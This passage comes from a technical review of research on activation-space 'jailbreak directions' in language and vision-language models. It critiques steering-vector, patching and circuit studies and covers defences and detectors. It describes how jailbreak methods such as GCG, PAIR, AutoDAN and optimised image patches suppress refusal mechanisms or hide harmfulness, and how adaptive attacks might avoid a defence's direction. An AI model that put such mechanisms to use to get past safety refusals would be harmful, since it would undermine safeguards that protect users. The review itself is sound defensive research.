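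Directions along which the activations ordinarily vary are a harder test than random ones. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, patching a random subspace from the original model into the trained one widened the gap by about 3%, but patching the eight directions of greatest variance eliminated 22% of it, as much as patching the mean difference did. Comparing the mean difference only with random subspaces would have made its effect look more specific than it was.

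An analyst can look for inert content in v1 by computing the average shift in harmless prompts when they are put in the attack's template, then splitting v1 into the part along that shift and the remainder. In the (5, 1) example, the template part points along (1, 0) and has no effect, so the whole effect comes from the remainder, which points along (0, 1). With real data, the template part may also have some effect, so each part is worth testing separately.

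The push along a direction from failed attacks should be as long as the push along v1. When testing on a family left out of the SVD, the analyst should choose the layer and the length of the push without looking at that family.

Side effects need separate measurements. *Genesis Steering* (2026) cites earlier work in which vectors from contrasting prompts mixed refusal with writing style and general capabilities. An analyst testing v1 as a defence could measure accuracy on ordinary tasks and the refusal rate for harmless requests, including some written in the attacks' templates. The templated requests matter because, in the (5, 1) example, ordinary prompts without the template would have revealed no harm.

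### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose a push along the direction raises the score for a behaviour by 2 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1.5 on the other 40%. The average rises by 0.6. Reporting only that average would make the direction seem moderately effective and hide its opposite effect on 40% of inputs.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets of two-option questions about behaviours and personality traits. They computed difference-in-means vectors for the Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B chat models and added them to the activations at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times their original length. For each question, they measured how much the model favoured the target answer at each strength and fitted a line to the seven values. They call the slope of this line the steerability. On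 several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, which means that the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on those questions.

Part of the variation depended on irrelevant features of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled A, others when it was B, and many depended on whether it was "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced these labels when computing the vectors, which can keep the label out of the average difference but doesn't make the vectors work equally well on every input.

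They also tested vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average, particularly on Qwen. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This could be a problem for a defence, which has to work when an attack has changed the model's usual behaviour.

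Braun looked for the causes of this unreliability on 36 such datasets. He found that a vector was more reliable when the individual differences agreed more closely and when the positive and negative activations were better separated along it. Vectors from his seven prompt formats tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, which suggests that the behaviour matters more than the format. He thinks some behaviours have non-linear representations that a single added vector cannot approximate well.

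An analyst can compute both of Braun's predictors from the shift matrix and the activations before intervening. They are useful warnings but can't replace the intervention. If every shift in the example were (5, 0), agreement and separation would be perfect, but pushing along v1 would have no effect.

### The patching illusion

A swap can also change the output by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units. It copies its input x to the first and third units, keeps the second at zero, and computes

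output = 2 × second unit + third unit

so the output equals x. The first unit is disconnected, since the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies.

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant units. For x = 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Swapping in the component along this direction from a run with x = 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5, although the third unit, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. Patching the first or second unit alone would not change the output.

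Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must name the person who receives an object. They trained a direction in one layer's neurons so that swapping the activations along it would reverse the model's information about the order of two names. This swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping the whole layer's activations slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights cancel, swapping along the remainder reduced the preference by only 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the running total that passes information between layers, the same procedure changed the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so they accepted that direction as genuine.

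Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the criticised training method, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this test would also reject the third unit of the small network, which is the obvious correct answer. Removing the part of this unit's direction that the output weights cancel leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

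That calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally requires scaling it to length one, and the scaled remainder restores the full output of 5. But the illusory direction's remainder differs only in length, so both directions pass the scaled test. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between them artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange their roles. They argue that in a real network such a rotation would have to mix different components.

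In their reply, Wu and colleagues also note that the swap in GPT-2 changed at most 4.2% of predictions, although the model solves 91.6% of these tasks, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a real signal may be spread over several components, so a partial change in preference can still be important. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information and reject the word "illusion". Even if both of their arguments are right, it is still odd that part of a layer had a large effect when the whole layer had none.

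### Effects larger than the attack's own

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains that oddity with the product (d·v)(g·v). For small changes, adding this product over a complete set of perpendicular directions gives g·d, the effect of patching the whole shift. One direction can therefore have more effect than the whole shift only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

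In the (5, 1) example, patching the whole shift, patching along v1 and patching along the causal axis each change the second coordinate by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between v1 and the causal axis changes it by 3.05, because this leaves out the perpendicular part of the shift, which contributes −2.05. The extra effect comes from converting some of the attack's inert movement into movement along the causal axis. Someone who searched for the largest effect would choose the halfway direction and might wrongly conclude that it isolates the cause better than v1 or the causal axis does.

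Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses in practice. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to produce the opposite answer moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, they removed most of the excess just before the output by changing only the training objective. Instead of rewarding ever larger effects, the new objective aimed to match the effect of replacing the entire input.

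SVD finds v1 without measuring its effect on the output, so it has no tendency to select a direction that exaggerates that effect. But an analyst who tries many singular vectors and layers and keeps the combination with the largest effect reintroduces that tendency. The right reference is the effect of patching the whole shift at the same layer, and a larger effect than that is not stronger evidence that the direction causes the behaviour. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching in the residual stream on similar grounds, since it chooses subspaces for their independence from one another, not for their effects.

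### Whether behaviour can identify a direction

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that behavioural testing can't single out one direction. A small push v changes the output by Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the next-token scores with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. In the (5, 1) example, (5, 1), (0, 1) and (−5, 1) all raise the second coordinate by 1, so observing the output can't reveal which of them the attacks use.

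The argument holds wherever such a v₀ exists, but the experiments are weak evidence that language models have many such v₀. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed difference-in-means vectors for five traits, such as formality, and added random perpendicular vectors to them. They compared the resulting texts using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. With ten perturbations per trait, d averaged 0.12 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 on Qwen2.5 3B, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. When they varied the topic and genre of the prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on familiar prompts. They attribute these higher values to noisy classifiers.

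Their measurements show that the perturbations did affect the next-token scores. A perturbation as long as the steering vector changed these scores 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. A vector with Jv₀ = 0 would have changed them by almost nothing.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector did. On Qwen, the ratio of the first change to the second was 0.67 to 0.73, which geometry alone predicts. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so replacing one with the other is a change √2 times as large as adding one to the other. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71.

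They also estimate the number of inert directions from the variance of the activations, which confuses variance with sensitivity. A direction along which the activations from 200 prompts hardly vary may still change the output when someone pushes the activations along it, as the dormant unit does. They acknowledge that they did not verify that low-variance directions have no effect on the output. With one activation from each prompt, at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would show no variance, regardless of how the network used them.

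Venkatesh and Kurapath also report that, for sentiment on Llama, the mean difference and a PCA vector had a cosine of −0.54 but gave similar scores, with a Cohen's d of 0.19. They conclude that very different vectors can be equivalent. It seems at least as likely that neither vector changed the sentiment score much. Comparing each with the unsteered model would help to decide between these explanations.

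Successful steering shows that the network uses some component of a vector, but not that the whole vector represents the behaviour. The shift matrix adds information that behaviour alone can't provide, because it shows where the attacks move the activations. In the example, the matrix rules out (−5, 1), but it can't show that the 5 has no effect. Gradients can show this, as can separate tests of the template part and the remainder.

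### Different vectors, largely the same circuit

Vectors with low cosines between them can also act through the same parts of a network. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three kinds of steering vector for refusal on two chat models. One was a difference-in-means vector, and the other two were trained on example responses with different objectives. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

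For each vector, the researchers looked for a circuit, meaning a subset of the connections between the network's components that reproduces most of the vector's effect. They estimated the importance of each connection, kept the most important ones, and held the rest at their unsteered values. On Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of 8,790 connections were enough to preserve 85% of the difference-in-means vector's effect, and the connections outside the circuit preserved almost none of it.

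The circuits for different vectors shared about 90% or more of their connections, measured as a fraction of the smaller circuit. Two random circuits, each containing 10% of the connections, would share only about 10%. The circuit found for each vector also preserved most of the other vectors' effects, while random circuits twice the size preserved less than 10%.

This is good evidence that the vectors act through shared circuitry downstream. It doesn't show that the circuitry is specific to refusal, because all three vectors were applied at the same layer and any switch between refusing and complying may need many of the same connections. A comparison with vectors for an unrelated behaviour would help test this. Cheng and colleagues also searched for circuits using only examples where steering had worked, so the results provide little evidence about why it fails.

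The circuit relied mainly on the content that attention copies between tokens. When the researchers froze the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, steering performance fell by only 8.83% across three model families. By contrast, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess effects of their trained directions inside the network came mostly from changes in these scores. Freezing the scores may therefore help an analyst check whether a direction works through an unusual mechanism.

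Cheng and colleagues could also set 85–96% of a vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect. This fits the idea that vectors can share the small part that produces the effect and differ mainly in parts that have little effect. For example, (5, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 5) have a cosine of only 0.04 but have the same effect on a network that reads only the second coordinate.

Low cosines between attack families are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, and the test on omitted families can also mislead. Suppose two families both work by moving the second coordinate, but one family's shift is (5, 1, 0) and the other's is (0, 1, 5). Removing the first family's v1 from the second family's attacks leaves 96% of their movement along that coordinate, so the attacks would probably still work. Before concluding that the families work differently, an analyst could check whether their shifts act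 through the same circuit.

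## Shared jailbreak directions in language and vision-language models

Few published studies of jailbreak directions run all of these tests, and most average the shifts instead of applying SVD. Zhang and colleagues used SVD for JBShield, but on randomly paired prompts. The studies below compute differences between averages or train probes, and use PCA only for plots or as one kind of probe. They provide evidence about whether attacks share a direction, but not about how well v1 would recover it.

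### One vector for each type of jailbreak

Ball and colleagues computed a separate vector for each type of jailbreak by averaging its shifts over 282 requests. For each of four easily jailbroken chat models, they kept the 12 to 14 types that worked best. Within each model, every pair of vectors had a positive cosine, and the average cosine ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across models. Scaling these vectors to length one and stacking them would give v1 an energy share of at least 53% on the model with the lowest average cosine and about 69% on the one with the highest.

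The jailbreak vectors all start from the same unattacked requests, and a shared baseline alone can produce cosines of about 0.5. Ball and colleagues partly address this with two control vectors. One comes from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and the other from contrasting happy and sad statements. Both had clearly lower cosines with the jailbreak vectors, although the gap was smaller on MPT 7B.

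The Italian vector is the more useful control because it has the same baseline. But a translation replaces the request's words, whereas most jailbreaks wrap the request in a template. The dataset contains a closer match, because several templates have a mirror image with similar wording and the opposite instruction. On Vicuna 13B, one template succeeded on 84% of requests and its mirror image on 5%. If vectors from the mirror images had cosines with the jailbreak vectors as high as those the jailbreak vectors have with each other, the similarity would have little to do with success. Ball and colleagues did not make this comparison, because they computed jailbreak vectors only for types that worked.

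In their 2024 preprint, Ball and colleagues also ran PCA on the individual shifts. The shifts clustered by jailbreak type, even for optimised suffixes, which are meaningless strings that differ from one request to the next. The types can still share a direction, because PCA centres the data first, which removes the movement they have in common.

For the causal test, the researchers scaled the vectors to the same length and subtracted one at a time from the activations at every token. They tried each vector on 20 successful attacks of each type. The low success rates reported earlier are averages that include the vector's own type, but one type among a dozen can't account for much of the result. The vector for optimised suffixes stopped every attack on the three models where the researchers tested it. Adding the vectors to unattacked requests also produced more compliance than adding a random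 vector did.

### A shared mechanism or a push towards refusal

Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that different jailbreaks share an underlying mechanism. Another explanation is that any strong enough push towards refusal would stop a jailbreak, even if different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms.

Several findings favour this explanation. Joad and colleagues' eleven refusal vectors did not come from jailbreaks, yet almost all of them made models refuse more. Ball and colleagues found that adding a harmfulness vector (the average difference between harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them) made models refuse harmless questions. On three of the four models, the jailbreak vectors had moderately high negative cosines with this vector, so subtracting a jailbreak vector also pushes the activations towards harmfulness.

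One of the weaker jailbreak types succeeded on only 26% of requests on Vicuna 13B, or about 92 of the 352. Its vector is an average of 282 shifts, so most of them must come from failed attempts. Subtracting this vector still cut the average success rate to 3%, about as low as subtracting vectors from much stronger jailbreaks did. The vector therefore probably captured something that isn't specific to successful attacks.

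The push was also strong enough to lower Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points. Qwen was the model on which the vectors stopped nearly every attack. The Vicuna models and MPT lost at most 2.8 points.

Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction, which helps to separate the explanations. The table gives the share of previously successful attacks that still succeeded, including for three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak.

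| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 35% | 57% |

The vectors lost about 71% of their advantage over a random vector on Vicuna 13B, 48% on Qwen, and only 3% on MPT. The Llama figures are based on 37 to 50 attacks per model. The last two Llama models have identical averages and standard deviations in the third column, which looks like a copying error.

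On most of the models, much of the effect came from pushing the activations back towards harmfulness. This fits a shared mechanism in which jailbreaks hide the harm and the rival explanation equally well. The result on MPT needs a different explanation, perhaps involving a refusal direction, since Zhao and colleagues found that models encode refusal separately from harmfulness.

An analyst could test the rival explanation by adding a refusal vector, computed from unattacked prompts and matched in length to the jailbreak vectors, to the successful jailbreaks. If it stopped them as often as the jailbreak vectors did, the transfer between types would be weak evidence about how jailbreaks work. The analyst could also reset each attack's component along another type's vector to its value without the attack, so that the correction is no larger than the attack's own shift.

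Ball and colleagues provide good evidence that the average shifts share a direction and that subtracting it causes refusals, but much weaker evidence that the attacks succeed by moving along that direction.

### Harmfulness and success rates

A jailbreak that hides a request's harmfulness should lower the cosine between the harmfulness vector and the activations at the end of the instruction. Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks did lower it on most models, but the size of the drop did not track the success rate. A type that embeds the request among poetry tasks produced one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33% of requests on Vicuna 13B. Another type produced a smaller drop on Qwen and succeeded on 96%. On MPT the drops were generally small, although several types succeeded on more than 80% of requests.

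This comparison is a weak test of prediction because the researchers measured the drops only on successful attacks. An attack type might succeed on the requests where it hides the most harmfulness, and the average over its successes would not reveal that. Comparing successes and failures within each type would be a better test.

Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse it, or that its tendency to follow instructions may override the refusal.

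### Refused and answered requests with images

Wei and colleagues propose much the same explanation for attacks that attach an image to an openly harmful request. In a PCA plot of activations from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first component separated harmful from harmless inputs, and the second separated the harmful requests the model refused from those it answered. An analyst who kept only the first component would have found a direction for harmful content and missed the one related to the attack's success. Many of the harmful answers contained warnings about the law or safety, which suggests that the model had detected the harm.

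Wei and colleagues estimated a jailbreak direction at each layer as the difference between the mean activations of answered and refused inputs. They used 50 inputs of each kind, choosing only those where a list of refusal phrases and two language-model judges agreed on the label. Inputs in both groups contain harmful text and an image, so the effects of these shared features largely cancel in the subtraction.

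The defence built on this direction measures how far an image shifts the activations along it and subtracts that shift. It does this only when the cosine between the image's shift and the direction exceeds 0.2. At a single layer, the correction returns the activations' component along the direction to its value without the image, which makes it a better test than subtracting a fixed vector at every token. However, the defence corrects several layers, and a correction at an early layer also affects later ones. If later layers subtract the shift measured in the uncorrected run, the total correction could exceed the shift caused by the attack.

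On LLaVA, removing the component lowered the attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4% on HADES, the dataset that supplied the direction, and from 81.4% to 11.7% on another dataset, MM-SafetyBench. Removing only half of the component lowered the rates less, to 46.2% and 52.5%. Removing an equally long component along a random direction left them nearly unchanged, at 84.2% and 81.7%. Adding the direction to refused requests changed most of the outcomes, while adding an equally long random vector changed very few.

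These random controls rule out general disruption more convincingly than Ball and colleagues' did, because the random push had almost no effect here. A more demanding comparison is with ShiftDC, an earlier defence that removes the image's movement along a direction separating harmful from harmless text. On the same HADES inputs, ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA only to 72.9%. The defences differ in other ways, but this result suggests that a direction for harmfulness is a poor substitute for one that separates answers from refusals.

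The direction is probably a small part of the shifts that the images cause. Wei and colleagues report cosines of roughly 0.3 or more between the direction and the shifts of successful attacks. At a cosine of 0.3, the direction accounts for only 9% of a shift's squared length. SVD on the same shifts might therefore return a direction for ordinary visual content instead, even though removing the component along the original direction stops most of the attacks.

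### Transfer to other datasets and kinds of harm

Wei and colleagues also computed directions from MM-SafetyBench and a third dataset, RedTeam2K, and tested the defence with each direction on all three datasets. Changing the source of the direction changed the success rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. The nine directions, one for each combination of dataset and kind of image, had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.7 in the layer tested.

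HADES divides its requests into five categories of harm, so the researchers could also estimate the direction from 50 answered and 50 refused inputs in one category and test it on the other four. In the table, each row is a test category, and each column after "No defence" is a source of the direction. Each figure is the percentage of attacks that succeeded on LLaVA.

| Test category | No defence | Animal harm | Financial harm | Privacy | Self-harm | Violence | All of HADES |
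|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal harm | 76.7 | – | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Financial harm | 90.7 | 25.4 | – | 19.8 | 24.6 | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| Privacy | 85.3 | 13.8 | 10.9 | – | 13.1 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| Self-harm | 80.0 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 9.5 | – | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Violence | 92.0 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 13.0 | – | 14.0 |

The source category made little difference. Financial requests remained the hardest to defend against even with the direction from the whole dataset, so the difficulty probably comes from the requests, not the transfer.

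This is strong evidence that the direction doesn't depend on the topic, but weaker evidence that different attack families share it, because every category uses the same method of attack. The researchers also tested the direction on images they had rotated, mirrored, encoded or optimised, and on attacks that shuffle the text and image. On LLaVA, success rates fell from 64–85% to 9–15%. But these are all image attacks, and the defence doesn't address jailbreaks that use only text. It was also less effective on LLaVA against HADES requests in which only the image conveyed the harm, lowering the success rate from 67.0% to 35.3%.

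Side effects were small. LLaVA's scores on two tests of ordinary visual questions did not change, and its score on a third fell from 32.1 to 31.6. The tests did not measure whether the model would refuse a harmless question paired with an image that resembles an attack.

An attacker who knows the direction might try to design an attack that avoids it. Wei and colleagues optimised an image patch with full access to the defended model, and it succeeded on at most 14% of 100 requests, compared with 12% for a patch optimised without knowledge of the defence. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack, so others might do better. The attacks also succeed less often on newer models. The images succeeded on only 2.4–7.0% of requests to Qwen3-VL-8B without any defence.

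Of the three claims, prediction and causation have the best evidence here. Projections onto the direction separated answered from refused inputs with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers, and the interventions worked both ways. The claim that attacks in general share the direction has not been tested beyond images.

### Detection without a cause

A direction can be useful for detecting attacks even if it doesn't cause them. In *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built the NearSide detector for two early models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They added optimised noise to ordinary photographs, then averaged the difference between the activations for the noisy and original images at the last input token. The resulting direction is the mean shift, not the top singular vector v1. NearSide projects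 each new input's activation onto this direction and flags the input if the projection exceeds a threshold halfway between the average projections for the original and noisy training images.

The training set and each test set contained 500 pairs per model. Huang and colleagues kept a pair only if two judges agreed that the noisy image had produced a harmful response and the original a harmless one. In the table, precision is the share of flagged inputs that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that were flagged. Each test set is named after the source of its harmful text.

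| Model | Test set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | HH-rlhf | 84.4% | 89.3% | 78.2% |
| LLaVA | Derogatory sentences | 94.0% | 99.5% | 88.4% |
| LLaVA | Harm-Data | 71.0% | 97.7% | 43.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | HH-rlhf | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Derogatory sentences | 81.1% | 98.4% | 63.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Harm-Data | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The low recall on Harm-Data comes mostly from the threshold. A different threshold would have given 87.6% recall on that set, but Huang and colleagues found that threshold by looking at the test results. A good direction can therefore still make a poor detector when the projections shift up or down on new data.

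NearSide did much better than JailGuard, a detector that compares a model's responses to altered copies of the image. JailGuard is a weak baseline here, since its accuracy was only 46–58% on test sets where guessing gives 50%. NearSide's speed advantage is more convincing. It processes the input only once and took 0.14 seconds on LLaVA, about 40 times faster than JailGuard.

The equal numbers of attacks and ordinary images also make the precision look better than it would be in practice. On LLaVA's HH-rlhf set, the figures imply that NearSide flagged about 9% of ordinary images. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 120 flagged images would be an attack.

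Huang and colleagues also transferred the direction between the two models with a linear map learned from ordinary inputs. Accuracy was 64–75% on LLaVA and 78–97% on MiniGPT-4, so the map preserved useful information, but there were often many false alarms.

These results don't show why the attacks succeed. The dataset excludes failed attacks, so the direction could reflect only the presence of optimised noise. That may be acceptable for a detector, or even useful if the detector also flags failed attempts. But the researchers should have tested images with random noise of the same size, because a detector that flags any noisy photograph would be much less useful.

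### From 99 prompts to nine

Interventions can look more effective than they are when an analyst selects the examples that responded. Chia and Pan (2025), in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, studied successful and failed jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the success and failure labels to choose three dimensions that separate the groups, and projected the activations onto them. They then computed a difference in means, subtracting the average of the failures from that of the successes, and converted the result back into a vector in the original space.

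A classifier trained on the activations predicted success with at most 69.4% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for one trained on a separate model's embeddings of the prompts. The activations therefore contained some information about success, but far less than in Wei and colleagues' study.

To test causation, Chia and Pan pushed the activations for failed prompts along the vector. They first ran each prompt twice and kept the 99 for which a language-model judge scored both responses as jailbreaks. They then ran these prompts five more times with the push and ten times without it. Only nine showed a statistically significant increase.

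The initial selection helps explain the drop. Sampled responses vary from run to run, so a prompt that succeeds half the time without any push has a one in four chance of passing two rounds, and inconsistent judging lets more such prompts through. The two initial rounds had no control runs to separate these prompts from the ones the push affected.

Some of the nine prompts may be false alarms. Chia and Pan used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split between the two sets of runs would be by chance, and counted results below 0.05. If the push had no effect, up to about two of the 99 prompts would still pass this test. Nine is more than that, so the push probably had some effect, but nobody can tell which of the nine it affected. With a standard correction for 99 tests, a prompt would count only if it succeeded on all five runs with the push and on none of the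 ten without it.

The random control was even weaker. The researchers created a random vector by shuffling the original vector's coordinates and tested it only on the nine prompts, with five steered runs and five unsteered runs for each. For a prompt that never succeeded without steering, the random vector needed four successes in five to reach significance, whereas the original vector had needed only three because it had more control runs. A fairer test would have run both vectors equally often on all 99 prompts and compared them directly.

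These results don't rule out a useful direction in this model, because the requests were all about cybersecurity and the researchers steered the model at only one layer. Still, the 9% figure covers only preselected prompts, so the rate across all failed prompts must have been lower.

### Representations and circuits

In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues examined whether attacks that change a model's representation of harm also change the components that produce refusals. They tested seven attack methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. They trained three kinds of probe, including one based on PCA, to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied the probes to successful jailbreaks rather than computing a direction from the attacks.

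On Llama 2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate on ordinary prompts from around the tenth layer onwards. They classified most jailbreaks as harmless in the early layers. Attacks that hide the request in a story or in code looked harmless in every layer, but those generated with AutoDAN and PAIR looked harmful by the last layer. He et al. caution that the probes' accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this distinction between harmful and harmless prompts when it refuses.

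For the circuit analysis, the researchers chose one word of assent and one of refusal, such as "Sure" and "Sorry", and calculated how much each attention head contributed directly to the difference between the two words' scores. One head, the refusal head, contributed most to refusing harmful prompts, and another, the assent head, contributed most to answering harmless ones. The table shows the activity of both heads in Llama 2 7B. The refusal head's activity is scaled so that its value on harmful prompts is 1, and the assent head's so that its value on harmless prompts is 1.

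| Prompts | Assent head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful, no attack | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The figures in He et al. don't support their conclusion that every attack method suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the assent head. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head almost unchanged, while GPTFuzz suppressed it and barely affected the assent head. On Vicuna 7B, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon left the refusal head at full activity.

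A small SVD shows how a single direction could hide this difference. Each row of the matrix is one method's change from the harmful prompts without an attack, in two coordinates. The top singular vector accounts for 87% of the energy, where the minimum possible with two coordinates is 50%. It combines more assent with less refusal, and every method moves the same way along it. But its cosine is 0.89 with GCG's change and only 0.57 with GPTFuzz's. Despite the high energy share, a defence that restored only the refusal head would do almost nothing against GCG.

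Across individual jailbreaks, the probes' estimate that a prompt was harmless correlated with the combined change in the two heads, with correlations ranging from 0.64 on Vicuna 7B to 0.79 on Llama 2 7B. Part of this correlation may come from how the researchers chose the heads, because they used the probe's direction to choose the two words and then used those words to choose the heads. Differences between attack methods could also produce a correlation in the pooled data even if there were none within any single method.

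The study shows that the two measures change together, but not that either causes the jailbreak, because it doesn't intervene on the heads' activity. Restoring the refusal head's activity during an attack, with other heads as controls, would test this more directly.

He and colleagues also followed both measures as the models wrote their responses. Some successful attacks first produced a refusal and then a harmful answer. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was highly active at the start, and the activations resembled those for an ordinary harmful prompt. The refusal signal faded and the answer began only later. A shift matrix built from the last prompt token would include this attack as a success, although its activations at that token still pointed towards refusal. Analysts should therefore separate delayed successes from immediate ones before computing v1, and measure the delayed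 ones' shifts at the point in the response where the refusal gives way.
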